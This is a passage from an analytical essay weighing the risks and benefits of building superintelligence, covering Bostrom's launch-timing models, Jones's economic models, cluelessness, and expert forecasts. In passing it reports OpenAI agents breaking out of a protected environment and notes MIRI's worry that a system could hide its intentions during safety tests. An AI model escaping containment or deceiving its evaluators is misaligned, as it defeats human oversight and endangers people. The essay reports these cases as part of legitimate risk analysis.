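| 10% | 19% | None | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
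| 50% | 3.4% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Very slow and very fast safety progress can both favour an early launch. If the risk falls by only 1 per cent a year, a year's delay does more harm than good, so the best choice in this model is to launch at once, even if there is a 50 per cent chance that everyone will die. If the risk falls by 90 per cent a year, it soon becomes so small that further delay adds little safety. At rates in between, a longer delay can be best, because each year still reduces the risk by a useful amount but it takes many years to reduce it enough.

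The waiting times depend heavily on the death rate, and the rate Bostrom uses is too high for short delays. His own figure of 170,000 deaths a day amounts to about 0.8 per cent of the world's population a year. He gets 2.5 per cent by assuming that people with an average of 40 years left die at a constant rate, when most people die late in life. If the risk falls by a tenth a year, using today's death rate lowers the launch threshold from 19 per cent to about 6 per cent. Someone who starts from a 20 per cent risk should then wait roughly ten years instead of eight months. Deaths would become more frequent as today's population aged, so many people would still die during a very long wait. If the risk starts at 5 per cent, launching at once is still slightly better.

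Bostrom then adds complications one at a time. With a discount rate of 3 per cent, a year of life 23 years from now counts for half as much as one today. This greatly reduces the value of living for centuries, since 1,400 years count for only about 33, and 40 years for about 18. The limit in the choice between now and never falls from 97 per cent to about 44. The next table shows the effect on waiting times when the risk falls by a tenth a year. Each row includes the changes in the rows above it.

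| Assumptions | Wait if the risk starts at 20% | At 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Longer lives only | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| 3% discount rate | 2.6 years | 11.3 years |
| Life after success is twice as good | None | 6.7 years |
| Extra years lose value | 1.1 years | 8.4 years |

Discounting usually favours waiting, because distant centuries count for less while a death next year counts almost in full. But if life after a successful launch would be far better than life today, discounting can favour an earlier launch, because an impatient person wants the better life to begin sooner.

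Medicine may also slow ageing without superintelligence. Bostrom says that if people became confident that ageing would slow by 90 per cent within five years, it might make sense to wait 50 years before launching superintelligence, because most people could expect to be alive then and researchers would have had decades to reduce the risk. He does not estimate how likely such a breakthrough is, though it could change the answer completely. If people had 200 years of life left instead of 40, and the risk fell by a tenth a year, his formula would favour launching once the risk reached about 4 per cent. Starting from 20 per cent, that would mean waiting about 16 years. Governments that wanted to make a long ban less harmful could therefore spend more on research into ageing.

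### Pausing at the last moment

The pace of safety research will probably vary. Bostrom expects moderate progress while researchers have only weaker systems to study. Once a superintelligence exists but hasn't been widely deployed, he expects a few weeks or months of very rapid progress, because researchers can examine the real system and use it in their work. He then expects progress to stay fast for about a year and slow as the easier problems run out.

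On these assumptions, the best plan is often to build superintelligence quickly, then pause for some months or a few years before deploying it. Bostrom's slogan for this is "swift to harbor, slow to berth". The treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted would instead stop development long before anyone had a superintelligence to study.

Pausing late works only if people can study such a system without losing control of it. MIRI thinks they may not be able to, and the OpenAI agents that broke out in July had been in a supposedly protected environment. Developers would also have to hold back a finished product while rivals were catching up. Bostrom would like a company that is ahead to use its lead to take precautions, but he concedes that today's leads are a few months at most.

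He also considers what to do when nobody knows how dangerous the system is. In this version of the model, the risk at the start of the pause is equally likely to be any of seven values between 1 and 99 per cent. Researchers run a test each time they cut the risk by another fifth, and the system fails with a probability equal to its current risk. If the risk stayed the same between tests, the chance of passing three in a row would be 73 per cent for a system with a 10 per cent risk, 51 per cent for one with a 20 per cent risk, and less than 1 per cent for one with an 80 per cent risk. The tests can therefore expose a very dangerous system, but they can't reliably distinguish a 10 per cent risk from a 20 per cent one.

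Bostrom finds that people do better if they launch when tests go well and keep working when they don't, rather than launching on a fixed date. This usually means launching within a year or two, unless the system was very dangerous to begin with. But Bostrom's model doesn't account for a system that hides its intentions during the tests, which is one of MIRI's main worries.

Bostrom shares many of his predecessors' worries about longer pauses, such as secret development and a sudden jump in progress afterwards. He adds that a national ban with an exception for defence could move AI research into the military, where it would be less open and safety work might be less competent. A temporary pause might also never end, because the people with the power to end it could keep putting off the launch. This is more likely under a single worldwide authority than among competing companies, one of which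 would probably lose patience.

### Dangers that superintelligence might remove

Besides disease and old age, a world without superintelligence would face a risk of global catastrophe that Bostrom expects to grow as other powerful technologies appear. An aligned superintelligence could advise governments on the likely consequences of major decisions, help them avoid wars and counter new biological weapons. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) also warns that delaying superintelligence could increase the risk from synthetic biology and molecular nanotechnology. Delay will tend to reduce the total risk if AI is more dangerous than all the other threats combined, and to increase it if AI is less dangerous.

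Nielsen's argument about recipes for ruin weakens this case, because a machine that could help governments stop an engineered plague could also help someone design one. Bostrom would reply that the world may become more dangerous before superintelligence arrives, as weaker AI systems make it easier to build biological weapons or swarms of armed drones. A long pause at that stage could then leave people exposed to these weapons without the best defence against them. When he doubles the yearly death rate during the pause to represent such dangers, the best pause becomes somewhat shorter.

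The case for haste looks much weaker if the aim is to preserve humanity rather than to save individuals from ordinary deaths. Bostrom cites a 2021 model by Binder, which compares the one-off risk of launching superintelligence with the risk that something else destroys humanity first. Under this model, people should wait another year if doing so would raise the chance of a successful launch by a larger proportion than the yearly risk that something else destroys humanity.

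If other dangers had a 0.1 per cent chance of destroying humanity each year, and the risk from AI fell by a tenth a year, the right time to launch superintelligence would be when the AI risk reached about 1 per cent. Starting from 20 per cent, that would take about 29 years. If the other dangers were ten times greater, the threshold would be about 9 per cent. Bostrom gets his threshold of 19 per cent from almost the same formula, but he uses individuals' yearly death rate of 2.5 per cent in place of the much smaller risk to humanity. The case for speed in his model therefore rests mainly on ordinary deaths, and only slightly on the possibility that superintelligence might prevent other catastrophes.

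### Whether wealth would justify the risk

Superintelligence could also make people enormously rich. *The A.I. Dilemma*, a 2023 working paper by the economist Charles Jones, compares this benefit with the risk of extinction. *American Economic Review: Insights* published a later version in 2024.

In his first model, AI makes consumption grow by 10 per cent a year, but each year of use carries a 1 per cent chance of human extinction. Americans value a year of life at about $250,000, roughly six times what an average person consumes in a year. This ratio rises as people get richer, because they have more to lose and gain less from further consumption. They should keep using AI until the ratio reaches ten, because the growth rate is ten times the yearly risk. If the yearly risk is 2 per cent, they shouldn't start using AI, because the ratio is already above the new limit of five.

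How long people should accept the 1 per cent risk depends on how quickly extra money loses its value to them, which economists represent with a number called γ (gamma). If γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to a person's wellbeing, and it makes sense to use AI for 40 years, accepting a one-in-three chance of extinction to become 55 times richer. If γ is 2, wellbeing has an upper limit however rich people become, and they should stop after four and a half years, when consumption has risen by 57 per cent and the total risk has reached 4 per cent.

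Jones's second model has a single risk of extinction at the start instead of a yearly one. The table shows the highest risk worth taking under different assumptions about what AI would bring. Without AI, consumption grows by 2 per cent a year and people live for 100 years on average.

| Value of γ | 10% yearly growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth and 200-year lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
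| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

When γ is 2 or more, even infinite wealth is not worth a 10 per cent risk of extinction, and getting rich without living longer would justify a risk of only a few per cent. Doubling lifespans would justify a much larger risk, because an extra year of life does not lose its value the way extra money does. At these values of γ, the case for accepting a large risk therefore depends almost entirely on medicine. Jones finds the results for a γ of 1 or less unappealing, since they imply that any risk short of certain extinction would be acceptable in return for infinite consumption.

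A lower discount rate, which gives more weight to the distant future, can lower or raise the acceptable risk. With infinite consumption and a γ of 3, it cuts the acceptable risk from 2.6 to 0.9 per cent if lifespans stay the same, because extinction would destroy a more valuable future. If lifespans double, it raises the acceptable risk from 27 to 91 per cent, because every later generation would also live longer.

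Jones recognised that waiting while safety improves might be best, but did not include it as an option. Houlden (2024) extended *The AI Dilemma* to include this option. After correcting an error in the code in 2025, Houlden found that pausing first is the best choice in some cases.

### What people would actually choose

Bostrom's and Jones's models treat a 10 per cent chance that everyone dies as equivalent to the certain death of 10 per cent of people. Bostrom says in a footnote that his probability of doom can also stand for the expected share of the population that dies at launch. His simplest model would then favour killing almost 97 per cent of people so that the rest could live for 1,400 years. Nearly everyone would find that monstrous, but it would leave some survivors to carry on, whereas a 97 per cent chance of extinction probably would not. Killing people may be worse than allowing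 a risky technology, but if so, life expectancy alone can't settle whether to launch. Jones acknowledges that many people see extinction as different from the same expected number of separate deaths, and that accounting for this could lower the acceptable risk.

Häggström objects that Bostrom counts how well people's lives go but largely ignores what they want. He suspects that most people would refuse even a 1 per cent chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 in return for living to 1,000. He offers no survey to support this, and people with a terminal illness might answer differently. Bostrom does consider that people care about one another, but he thinks the resulting preferences may roughly cancel out. For example, a grandmother might want a later launch for her grandchildren's sake, while they might want an earlier one for hers.

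But many people also want humanity to survive after everyone they know has died, and nothing offsets that wish. If the risk starts at 20 per cent and falls by a tenth each year, the best wait under Bostrom's formula is eight months. It rises to about seven years if people care about humanity's survival as much as about their own 1,400 years of life. A model that counts only people alive today can therefore still give a good deal of weight to humanity's future, if those people do.

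Häggström also finds it shocking that Bostrom never mentions consent. He would want a solid majority of the world's population to agree before anyone launched superintelligence. Bostrom notes that the old, the sick and the poor generally have more reason to want an early launch than people who are young and comfortable. A majority could therefore impose an early launch or a delay on people with good reason to oppose it.

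Häggström's angriest charge is that the restriction to existing people works as "a kind of deniability clause", which lets Bostrom argue for speed without taking responsibility for the recommendation. This is only partly fair. The restriction is in the paper's subtitle, and the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* opens by warning that other important factors affect which timeline is best overall. But Bostrom states some of his conclusions more confidently than his models justify. In the working paper, he calls it "clear" that people alive today can expect to live longer if superintelligence arrives reasonably soon. In the online version he calls this "plausible", which is more accurate because the result depends on an unproven cure for ageing.

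## The case that nobody yet knows the sign

MIRI expects superintelligence to kill everyone, while Bostrom thinks it may be most people's best chance of a long life. A third position is that neither side has justified its conclusion. People who hold it think not only that the probabilities are uncertain, but that an argument nobody has yet discovered, or managed to weigh, could reverse the answer.

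### Arguments that reverse the answer

The main idea behind this position comes from a talk Bostrom gave twelve years before he calculated launch dates. *Crucial Considerations and Wise Philanthropy* (Bostrom, 2014) defines a crucial consideration as one that would overturn people's conclusions about where to direct their efforts if they took it into account. His example is a hiker who works out how much water to carry and which way to head, then notices that the compass needle has come loose, so that even flawless calculations are no use for choosing a direction.

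Bostrom uses the term "deliberation ladder" for a series of crucial considerations that each reverse the previous conclusion. His ladder for nanotechnology begins with its uses in medicine and manufacturing, which are a reason to fund it. But terrorists could make weapons with it, which is a reason not to. If somebody will develop it anyway, responsible people should develop it first. They are already ahead, though, so extra money would only leave less time to prepare. But nobody will prepare seriously until a large project is under way, so perhaps one should start at once. Then again, superintelligence could remove the dangers of nanotechnology, but nanotechnology could not remove those of superintelligence, so nanotechnology should come second. Bostrom added another step and saw no reason to think it was the last.

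A similar ladder is easy to build for superintelligence. The next table uses the earlier scale, where extinction is 0 and a secure future without superintelligence is 1, with a successful launch worth 1.2. The numbers are invented, and each row keeps the assumptions of the rows above it except those it changes.

| Consideration added | Build now | Build later | Never build | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
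| Superintelligence has a 20% chance of killing everyone | 0.96 | – | 1.00 | Never |
| Without it, something else has a 10% chance of doing so | 0.96 | – | 0.90 | Now |
| A tenth of successful launches lead to a lasting tyranny worth 0.2 | 0.88 | – | 0.90 | Never |
| Delay halves the risk from AI but adds a 3% risk of extinction from something else | 0.88 | 0.96 | 0.90 | Later |
| After a delay, 30% of successes lead to tyranny, because worse people are in charge | 0.88 | 0.79 | 0.90 | Never |

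None of these considerations is far-fetched, yet the best choice changes with every row. It changes so easily because success is worth only slightly more than the baseline. If success were worth 10, never building would be the worst choice in every row, and only the best date would change. Someone who expects enormous benefits could therefore be fairly sure that people should build superintelligence eventually, but have no idea whether they should do it soon.

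Naming an opposing consideration is also much easier than showing that it is large enough to reverse the answer. Bostrom advises people to change their estimates by less than a striking new argument seems to warrant, because another may follow.

His own views show how much the answer can depend on whose lives count. In the talk he guessed that AI should arrive a little more slowly, and he couldn't tell whether faster economic growth was good or bad. He thought even a secretary who set up a useful mailing list for Oxford's computer scientists might make the world worse by speeding up AI. In his later models, which count only people alive today instead of the whole future of civilisation, faster AI development is often better.

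Bostrom suggests that such reversals are rarer in ordinary life because billions of people have tried to find work, stay healthy and raise families, and others have learned from their mistakes. Nobody has comparable experience of steering a civilisation through a singularity.

### Cluelessness and unawareness

Somebody who doesn't know how a coin will land can still say that heads and tails are equally likely. Much ignorance about the future is like this. In an example from the philosopher Hilary Greaves's *Cluelessness* (2016), helping an old lady across the road delays other people by a few seconds, which affects which children they have, and one of those children may become a murderous dictator. But walking past her could lead to a dictator in the same way. The two possibilities cancel out, leaving only the benefit to the old lady. Greaves calls this simple cluelessness and doesn't consider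 it a problem.

Complex cluelessness is harder to deal with. It arises when people have some reasons to think that one option would have much better long-run effects, other reasons to think the opposite, and no clear way to weigh them. Greaves gives the example of a charity that distributes bed nets against malaria. The nets save children's lives, which also affects population size, and there are reasonable arguments both that a larger population would do harm and that it would do good. Because these arguments are not symmetrical, nobody can assume that they cancel out.

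The case that superintelligence would kill everyone is largely about how training shapes a system's goals, while the case that it would save people is about medicine, ageing and other threats. We have no reason to expect such different arguments to be equally strong.

Greaves explores the idea that people in this position should have a range of probabilities instead of a single one. Suppose the evidence is compatible with any chance of success from 60 to 95 per cent. If success is worth 1.25, as in the earlier example with modest benefits, the break-even probability is 80 per cent. Building is then worse than the baseline at the lower end of the range and better at the upper end.

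This is different from a tie, which a small bonus would break. If two routes home are equally good, a free coffee on one is reason enough to take it. Here, raising the value of success to 1.26 only lowers the break-even probability to 79 per cent, which is still well inside the range, so the sign remains unknown. But a wide range doesn't always leave the sign unknown. If success is worth 10, the break-even probability is 10 per cent, and every probability in the range favours building.

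Some people reject such ranges. A commenter on *Andreas Mogensen's Maximal Cluelessness*, a forum page about another philosopher's version of the problem, argues that a rational person's probabilities should be precise. Greaves admits that this may be right. She also points out that choosing a job or deciding whether to have children can involve the same kind of cluelessness, and most people cope. That is only slightly reassuring about superintelligence, because people choosing a job can learn from those who did it before them and can usually leave. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* argues instead that her distinction between simple and complex cases fails and that cluelessness is a worse problem than she believes.

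Even a range of probabilities assumes that people know what might happen. Somebody in 1925 who was trying to judge the next century of technology could hardly have estimated the effects of social media, because nobody had thought of it. This is called unawareness. *Unintended Consequences* (2026) models a person who expects a surprise but cannot describe the world after it. The value of each option is then

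**(chance of a surprise × guessed value of a surprise) + (chance of no surprise × expected value of the foreseen outcomes)**

Suppose the foreseen outcomes are worth 1.5 on average if people build superintelligence and 1 if they don't. The chance of an outcome that nobody foresaw is 50 per cent if they build it and 10 per cent if they don't. Building is then better only if an unforeseen outcome is worth more than 0.375 on average, which is much better than extinction but much worse than a secure future.

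The unknown outcomes of building superintelligence and of not building it don't cancel out, because building it makes a surprise more likely. Without some idea of what the surprises would be, nobody can assume that the good ones would balance the bad ones. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, note that the last century was full of chaos and tragedy but left the world richer, freer and more knowledgeable. That is some reason to guess that surprises will be good on balance. But people can only look back on a history in which no surprise killed everyone, so this evidence is skewed toward good outcomes.

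DiGiovanni (2026) defends a stronger conclusion in *Cluelessness*, a forum post with the same title as Greaves's paper. He argues that people who want to do good impartially are so unaware of what might happen that they should suspend judgment about which actions would achieve it. *The Train to Arbitraryland*, a reply, objects that nobody can say when to stop trusting a best guess and suspend judgment instead. DiGiovanni's argument is less troubling for a government that mainly wants its citizens to survive the next fifty years, since it has much less to foresee. But an intelligence explosion could bring centuries' worth of surprises within those fifty years.

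### Safety work that could do harm

Nearly everyone in the debate wants AI to be safer, but even this may have an uncertain sign. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne, in *AI Safety*, a paper subtitled "A Climb to Armageddon?", imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. When she is four feet up, she asks for chalk. The chalk will help her climb higher but won't keep her from falling, so it could turn a few broken bones into a fatal accident. Their argument about AI has four premises:

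1. AI will cause a serious failure at some point. (One definition they offer is an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.)
2. The more powerful AI is when it first fails, the worse things will be.
3. Safety work postpones the first failure until AI is more powerful.
4. People shouldn't do something if they expect it to make things worse.

The earlier story of a small city whose rescue leads to a worse disaster follows the same pattern.

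The argument depends heavily on its first premise. Suppose the first failure would kill a million people without safety work, and a hundred million if safety work delays it. If a failure is certain either way, the safety work adds 99 million deaths. If the safety work might prevent the failure, it has to succeed more than 99 per cent of the time to reduce expected deaths. If the later failure would be only ten times as deadly as the earlier one, it has to succeed more than 90 per cent of the time. The argument can therefore hold even if safety work is fairly likely to succeed, as long as the damage grows quickly enough.

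Cappelen and colleagues doubt that safety work could be that reliable, because it depends on fallible people and devices. Near-perfect control gets harder and harder to achieve, while causing damage takes no precision. AI could also help with safety, but even if its power to protect always roughly matched its power to harm, one brief lapse could be disastrous.

The argument also depends on what happens after a small failure. If developers carry on as before, the big failure will come anyway, and safety work that prevented the small one would have saved lives. Cappelen and colleagues illustrate this with a terrorist who plans to blow up a village, a town and a city. Saving the village makes the first attack bigger, but people should obviously save it. They answer that nobody can be sure a final AI catastrophe is coming, and that an early disaster might make people more careful. The July break-in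 by OpenAI's agents gives some support to both sides, because it helped persuade Amodei that companies should slow down, but companies are still building more capable models.

Cappelen and colleagues present their argument as a puzzle, and they grant that it does not apply to some precautions. In the climbing analogy, handles fixed to the rock would help the climber get higher, but she could also grab them on the way down. Safety research is therefore easier to defend if it limits the damage from a failure as well as making one less likely.

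### Whether intelligence is an advantage

People who look forward to superintelligence usually assume that intelligence is valuable. *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* (Klotz, August 2026) disputes this on evolutionary grounds. Horseshoe crabs have survived for more than 450 million years, about 1,500 times as long as *Homo sapiens*, without anything like general intelligence. When an asteroid impact wiped out roughly 76 per cent of species 66 million years ago, the survivors tended to be small animals that had varied diets and lived in burrows or water. Mammals' brains grew larger only afterwards. Among mammals today, species with larger brains are at greater risk of extinction because they have longer pregnancies, wean their young later and have smaller litters.

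Klotz adds that general intelligence seems to be the only survival strategy that creates threats to the species that has it, such as nuclear war and engineered pandemics. A machine with general intelligence could also change the world in ways it did not predict, so even a well-aligned one might create such threats.

This argument assumes that long survival is the right measure of success, that one species shows what general intelligence leads to, and that machines would resemble people in this respect. All three assumptions are doubtful. Horseshoe crabs are a group of related genera, so it is unfair to compare them with a single species. They are also one of evolution's successes, and Klotz acknowledges that many other lineages without general intelligence may have died out. The objection he finds most compelling is that an intelligent species might deflect an asteroid. He replies that no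 intelligent species has yet prevented its own extinction, and that people seem to create new dangers faster than they learn to control them.

A bigger problem with applying the argument to superintelligence is that humanity already has general intelligence, so the choice is whether to add machine intelligence to it. If human intelligence has put the species in danger of destroying itself, the future isn't secure without superintelligence, which is one of Bostrom's reasons for wanting to build it. The evolutionary evidence could therefore support either side, depending on whether the machines would remove more danger than they added. Klotz concludes more cautiously that the value of general intelligence is an open question and that people who want to build it should have to show that the risks are manageable.

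### What alignment would leave unsolved

MacAskill and Moorhouse think that the outcome of superintelligence depends on more than alignment. Many others who expect superintelligence think that an aligned one could solve all the other problems, but MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI to compress a century of technological progress into less than a decade, while people go on thinking and negotiating at their usual speed. If history had moved ten times faster, the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours. Robert F. Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, believed that the United States would have taken a much riskier course if it had been forced to decide within 24 hours.

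They list the challenges such a decade would bring and ask which ones people could leave until an aligned superintelligence can help.

| Challenge | Why it may not be able to wait |
|---|---|
| AI systems take control | This could happen before anyone has an aligned superintelligence |
| New weapons, such as engineered diseases and swarms of tiny drones | Weaker AI may be enough to develop them |
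| A person, company or government seizes power | Whoever does so will control the superintelligence too |
| AI spreads persuasive falsehoods | It may damage public debate before it can help to repair it |
| Digital minds may deserve rights | Early laws and habits may be hard to change |
| Countries and companies compete for resources in space | A new treaty could come by about 2027, and the last one has lasted nearly 60 years |
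| Rivals gain by being reckless, or make their own values permanent | They may agree to limits only while nobody knows who will win |

The United States and China might each prefer a guaranteed 20 per cent share of the world's power and resources to a 20 per cent chance of controlling everything. They could agree in advance to share, but once one had won, the winner would have no reason to agree. Most other challenges can wait. MacAskill and Moorhouse see little value in preparing now for nanotechnology or for technologies that reshape people's preferences, since both will probably come late. They also accept that there may be challenges nobody has imagined.

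These challenges make it harder to estimate the chance of a good outcome. Suppose five of them could each ruin the future, and people have a 90 per cent chance of handling each one well. If the results were independent, the chance of handling all five well would be 59 per cent. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect the results to be linked, because a society that reasoned well would do better at all of them, which would raise the figure. They don't predict disaster, and they also list opportunities, such as shared wealth and AI systems that help rivals reach agreements.

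They also show how people with the same aim can want opposite policies. They would like the intelligence explosion to be slower at its peak, and one way to do this is to develop better algorithms sooner, which would leave less room for sudden improvement later. The treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted would restrict much of that research to gain time.

### What not knowing can justify

Not knowing the sign of superintelligence doesn't mean that good and bad outcomes are equally likely. A doctor who can't yet tell whether a lump is cancerous may still think it probably isn't, and someone who admits that the sign is unknown may still think it is probably negative. The stakes may not be equal either, since nobody can reverse extinction, and a future full of suffering could be even worse.

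A more practical worry is that ignorance becomes an excuse for doing nothing. AI companies are already trying to build superintelligence, so a government that waits to learn the sign before it acts has in effect let them go ahead. But a government that bans superintelligence in the meantime is also choosing without knowing the sign. Since ignorance alone doesn't favour either policy, choosing between them requires some view about which mistake would be worse or harder to correct.

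There may also be too little time to find out. *AI Risk and Opportunity*, the 2012 introduction to the series that includes lukeprog's timeline, listed questions to answer, including how hard it would be to build a friendly AI, how fast AI would take off, how to avoid an arms race, and how AI compares with other existential risks. It warned that people can't try several intelligence explosions and see which one works best. Fourteen years later, METR has begun to measure how much AI speeds up AI research, but MIRI and its critics still disagree sharply about how hard alignment is. If AI keeps advancing at the faster pace that METR found at Anthropic, researchers will have less time to answer the remaining questions.

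AI could also speed up the investigation. MacAskill and Moorhouse hope it will become better than people at forecasting and will help people think through strategy. But researchers would then be relying partly on AI systems to judge whether it was wise to build more powerful ones.

### What an investigation would measure

The 2012 questions were mostly about how to make an intelligence explosion go well. To find out whether building superintelligence would be net bad, researchers would need to estimate each part of the comparison with the baseline.

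| Unknown | What researchers could measure |
|---|---|
| Chance of failure | How often training produces goals that nobody intended, and whether this becomes rarer as systems become more capable |
| Speed of change | Whether AI keeps accelerating AI research, and at how many companies |
| Value of success | How many deaths AI-designed medicines prevent, and how much people could achieve with existing AI tools |
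| Value of the baseline | The yearly risk from pandemics and war, and whether AI helps attackers more than defenders |
| Benefit of waiting | How much a year of safety research reduces failures in the next generation of systems |
| Side effects of safety work | Whether safer systems fail later but do more damage |

Research could change the answer only if its results might move an estimate past the break-even point. If the chance of success is between 60 and 95 per cent, narrowing that range would be of little use to someone who is sure that success is worth 10. Finding out whether success is worth 10 or only 1.25 would be much more useful. For someone who already knows that it is worth 1.25, it would be more useful to study the chance of success.

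Tests on weaker systems may not show how a superintelligence would behave, and no experiment can settle how much people who don't exist yet should count. Nobody can list outcomes they haven't thought of, but researchers could record how often a new argument reverses the best available answer. The current answer would deserve little trust if such arguments kept appearing every few months, and more if many people searched hard for several years without finding one.

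## What forecasters expect

Nobody can measure most of these unknowns yet, but researchers can ask well-informed people to estimate them. The most useful attempt is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), launched in June 2025 by the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict the future. In 2026 the institute asked the panel to estimate the harms of rapid AI progress and, a few weeks later, asked the same panel to estimate the benefits.

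### Harms and benefits from one panel

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a monthly survey of 339 experts. They are highly cited AI scientists, prominent economists, technical staff at leading AI companies and policy specialists, the sort of people governments tend to consult. Members of the public and 60 superforecasters also take the survey, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*. Superforecasters are people with an outstanding record in forecasting tournaments, mostly about geopolitics. The experts spend a median of 44 minutes on each survey and explain their answers in writing.

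Many of the questions come in two versions. In one, AI progress up to 2030 is slow and AI is a capable assistant to human workers. In the other, progress is rapid and AI can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. The table gives the median expert's answers. The forecasts of harms come from *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) and those of benefits from *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, both by the Forecasting Research Institute. A catastrophe means that more than a tenth of the world's population dies within five years.

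| Forecast | If progress is slow | If progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe by 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| AI catastrophe by 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| AI catastrophe by 2100 | 2% | 10% |
| Cybercrime losses reported to the FBI in 2031 | $46 billion | $70 billion |
| Deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria in 2050 | 1.65 million | 500,000 |
| US life expectancy in 2100 | 85 | 95 |
| World life satisfaction in 2040, out of 10 | 5.5–5.6 | 5.5–5.6 |

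Optimists and pessimists on the panel agreed that faster progress is more dangerous because it leaves governments and society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether a disaster would kill a tenth of humanity, since some expected smaller accidents to lead to protective rules first. Half of the extra risk comes by 2050, while the ten extra years of life are forecast for 2100, when most of today's adults will have died.

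The panel also estimated the risk of a catastrophe from any cause. If progress is rapid, the median expert puts it at 15 per cent by 2100 and attributes about two thirds of it to AI. If progress is slow, AI's share is roughly 30 per cent, which would make the total about 7 per cent. On these figures, the risk from everything other than AI is about 5 per cent in both cases. Bostrom hopes that superintelligence would protect people from wars and engineered plagues, but the panel doesn't seem to expect much protection of that kind from rapid progress. (This is a rough inference, because it divides one median by another, and some panellists thought AI would play a part in almost any future catastrophe.)

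The benefits are large by ordinary standards. American life expectancy is now 79, so a rise to 95 would add 16 years, more than the 13 the country gained between 1946 and 2023. But 95 is far below the 1,400 years that Bostrom assumes. Either most of these experts doubt that very capable AI would stop ageing, or they were picturing AI much weaker than superintelligence. Many forecasters also doubted that new treatments would do much about the three diseases in the near term, since people die of them mainly because of poverty and inadequate health systems.

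If progress is rapid, the median expert expects rich countries' economies to grow by 5 per cent in 2050, compared with about 2 per cent a year over the past two decades. Jones assumed 10 per cent in his models, and the median expert gives a one-in-ten chance of growth at least that high. Poorer countries would gain less, with growth staying close to 6 per cent, as in the 2000s. Some respondents feared that AI and robots would bring manufacturing back to rich countries and block the usual route out of poverty.

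Most surprisingly, no group's median forecast for the world's average life satisfaction exceeds 6.1 out of 10 in any scenario, compared with 5.44 in 2025. Some respondents thought that the new wealth would not be widely shared, or that AI could leave people without a sense of purpose. These forecasts count against the assumption, in some of Bostrom's models, that life after a successful launch would be twice as good. But neither the 2008 financial crisis nor the COVID-19 pandemic changed the global score much, so it may be a poor measure of how well people's lives are going. People may also be very glad to live ten years longer even if they are no more satisfied than before.

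### A rough sum in years of life

One can compare the harms with the benefits by converting both into years of life. The following illustrative calculation assumes that the world population is 9 billion and that each person who dies in a catastrophe loses 40 years.

Rapid progress adds 8 percentage points to the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2100. If a catastrophe kills 10 per cent of people, or 900 million, the added risk amounts to 72 million expected deaths (8 per cent of 900 million). If each person who dies loses 40 years, the expected loss is about 2.9 billion years of life. Ten more years for each of 340 million Americans would add 3.4 billion years, so the gain from rapid progress slightly exceeds the expected loss.

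The result changes completely if a catastrophe kills everyone, or if the whole world lives ten years longer.

| | Only Americans live longer | Everyone lives longer |
|---|---|---|
| A catastrophe kills 10% of people | 0.5 billion years gained | 87 billion gained |
| A catastrophe kills everyone | 25 billion lost | 61 billion gained |

The gain in the top left cell is so small that slightly different assumptions would turn it into a loss. This would happen if the average catastrophe killed more than about 12 per cent of people, instead of exactly 10, or if the extra risk were 10 points instead of 8. The institute defined a catastrophe as killing *more* than 10 per cent, so the average death toll must be higher than the calculation assumes.

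But that cell also leaves out every benefit outside the United States. Suppose the gap in deaths from the three diseases grew steadily from zero in 2026 to 1.15 million a year in 2050, then stayed there for the rest of the century. Rapid progress would prevent about 71 million deaths, almost exactly as many as the extra catastrophes would cause. That estimate is probably too high, because even with slow progress, doctors and governments would keep reducing deaths from these diseases after 2050.

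If everyone lives longer, rapid progress comes out ahead even when every catastrophe means extinction, but by a much smaller margin than in Bostrom's calculation. A person who has 40 years left and stands to gain ten more should accept at most a 20 per cent risk of death, whereas the limit was 97 per cent with Bostrom's figure of 1,400 years. The table also leaves out the people who would never be born if humanity went extinct.

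Combining medians in this way can also mislead because expected deaths depend on the average probability, and a few very worried people can pull the average far above the median. If five forecasters put the risk at 1, 2, 10, 30 and 50 per cent, the median is 10 per cent but the average is almost 19. A few forecasters who expect people to live for centuries would do the same to the average benefit. Murphy and colleagues' earlier surveys suggest that this matters, since about half of the total variation in the forecasts came from disagreement between experts and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty.

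### Expecting both accidents and progress

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the results of a survey of its panel in April and May. In the survey, 57.5 per cent of experts, 69.8 per cent of superforecasters and 42.0 per cent of the public predicted that AI's overall effect on the United States over the next 20 years would be somewhat or very positive.

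People can think AI is dangerous and still expect it to do more good than harm. In the following survey, the median expert gave a 62 per cent chance that, by 2050, AI would cause an event that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion of damage. The median superforecaster said 70 per cent, and the median member of the public said 35 per cent. Yet superforecasters were the most optimistic about AI overall, and the public was the least optimistic.

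The majority view among experts is some evidence that AI will do more good than harm over the next two decades, but weak evidence about superintelligence. The panel gave an 80 per cent chance that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would exist before 2100, and its median date, if that happens, was 2050. The institute defines AGI as an affordable system that outperforms all but the best professionals at nearly every kind of non-physical work. The two decades after the survey end in 2046, so many of these experts may have been judging a period mostly before AGI arrives. Someone could expect AI to do a lot of good until then and still want governments to ban superintelligence.

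The panel's median expert and median superforecaster both gave even odds that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June, two days after the survey closed, the American government suspended foreigners' access to two Anthropic models. Anthropic had already released them, so the suspension didn't count as restricting an initial release. The forecasts are evidence against the view that governments won't intervene, though blocking one release is much easier than enforcing a worldwide ban.

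### What AI researchers have said

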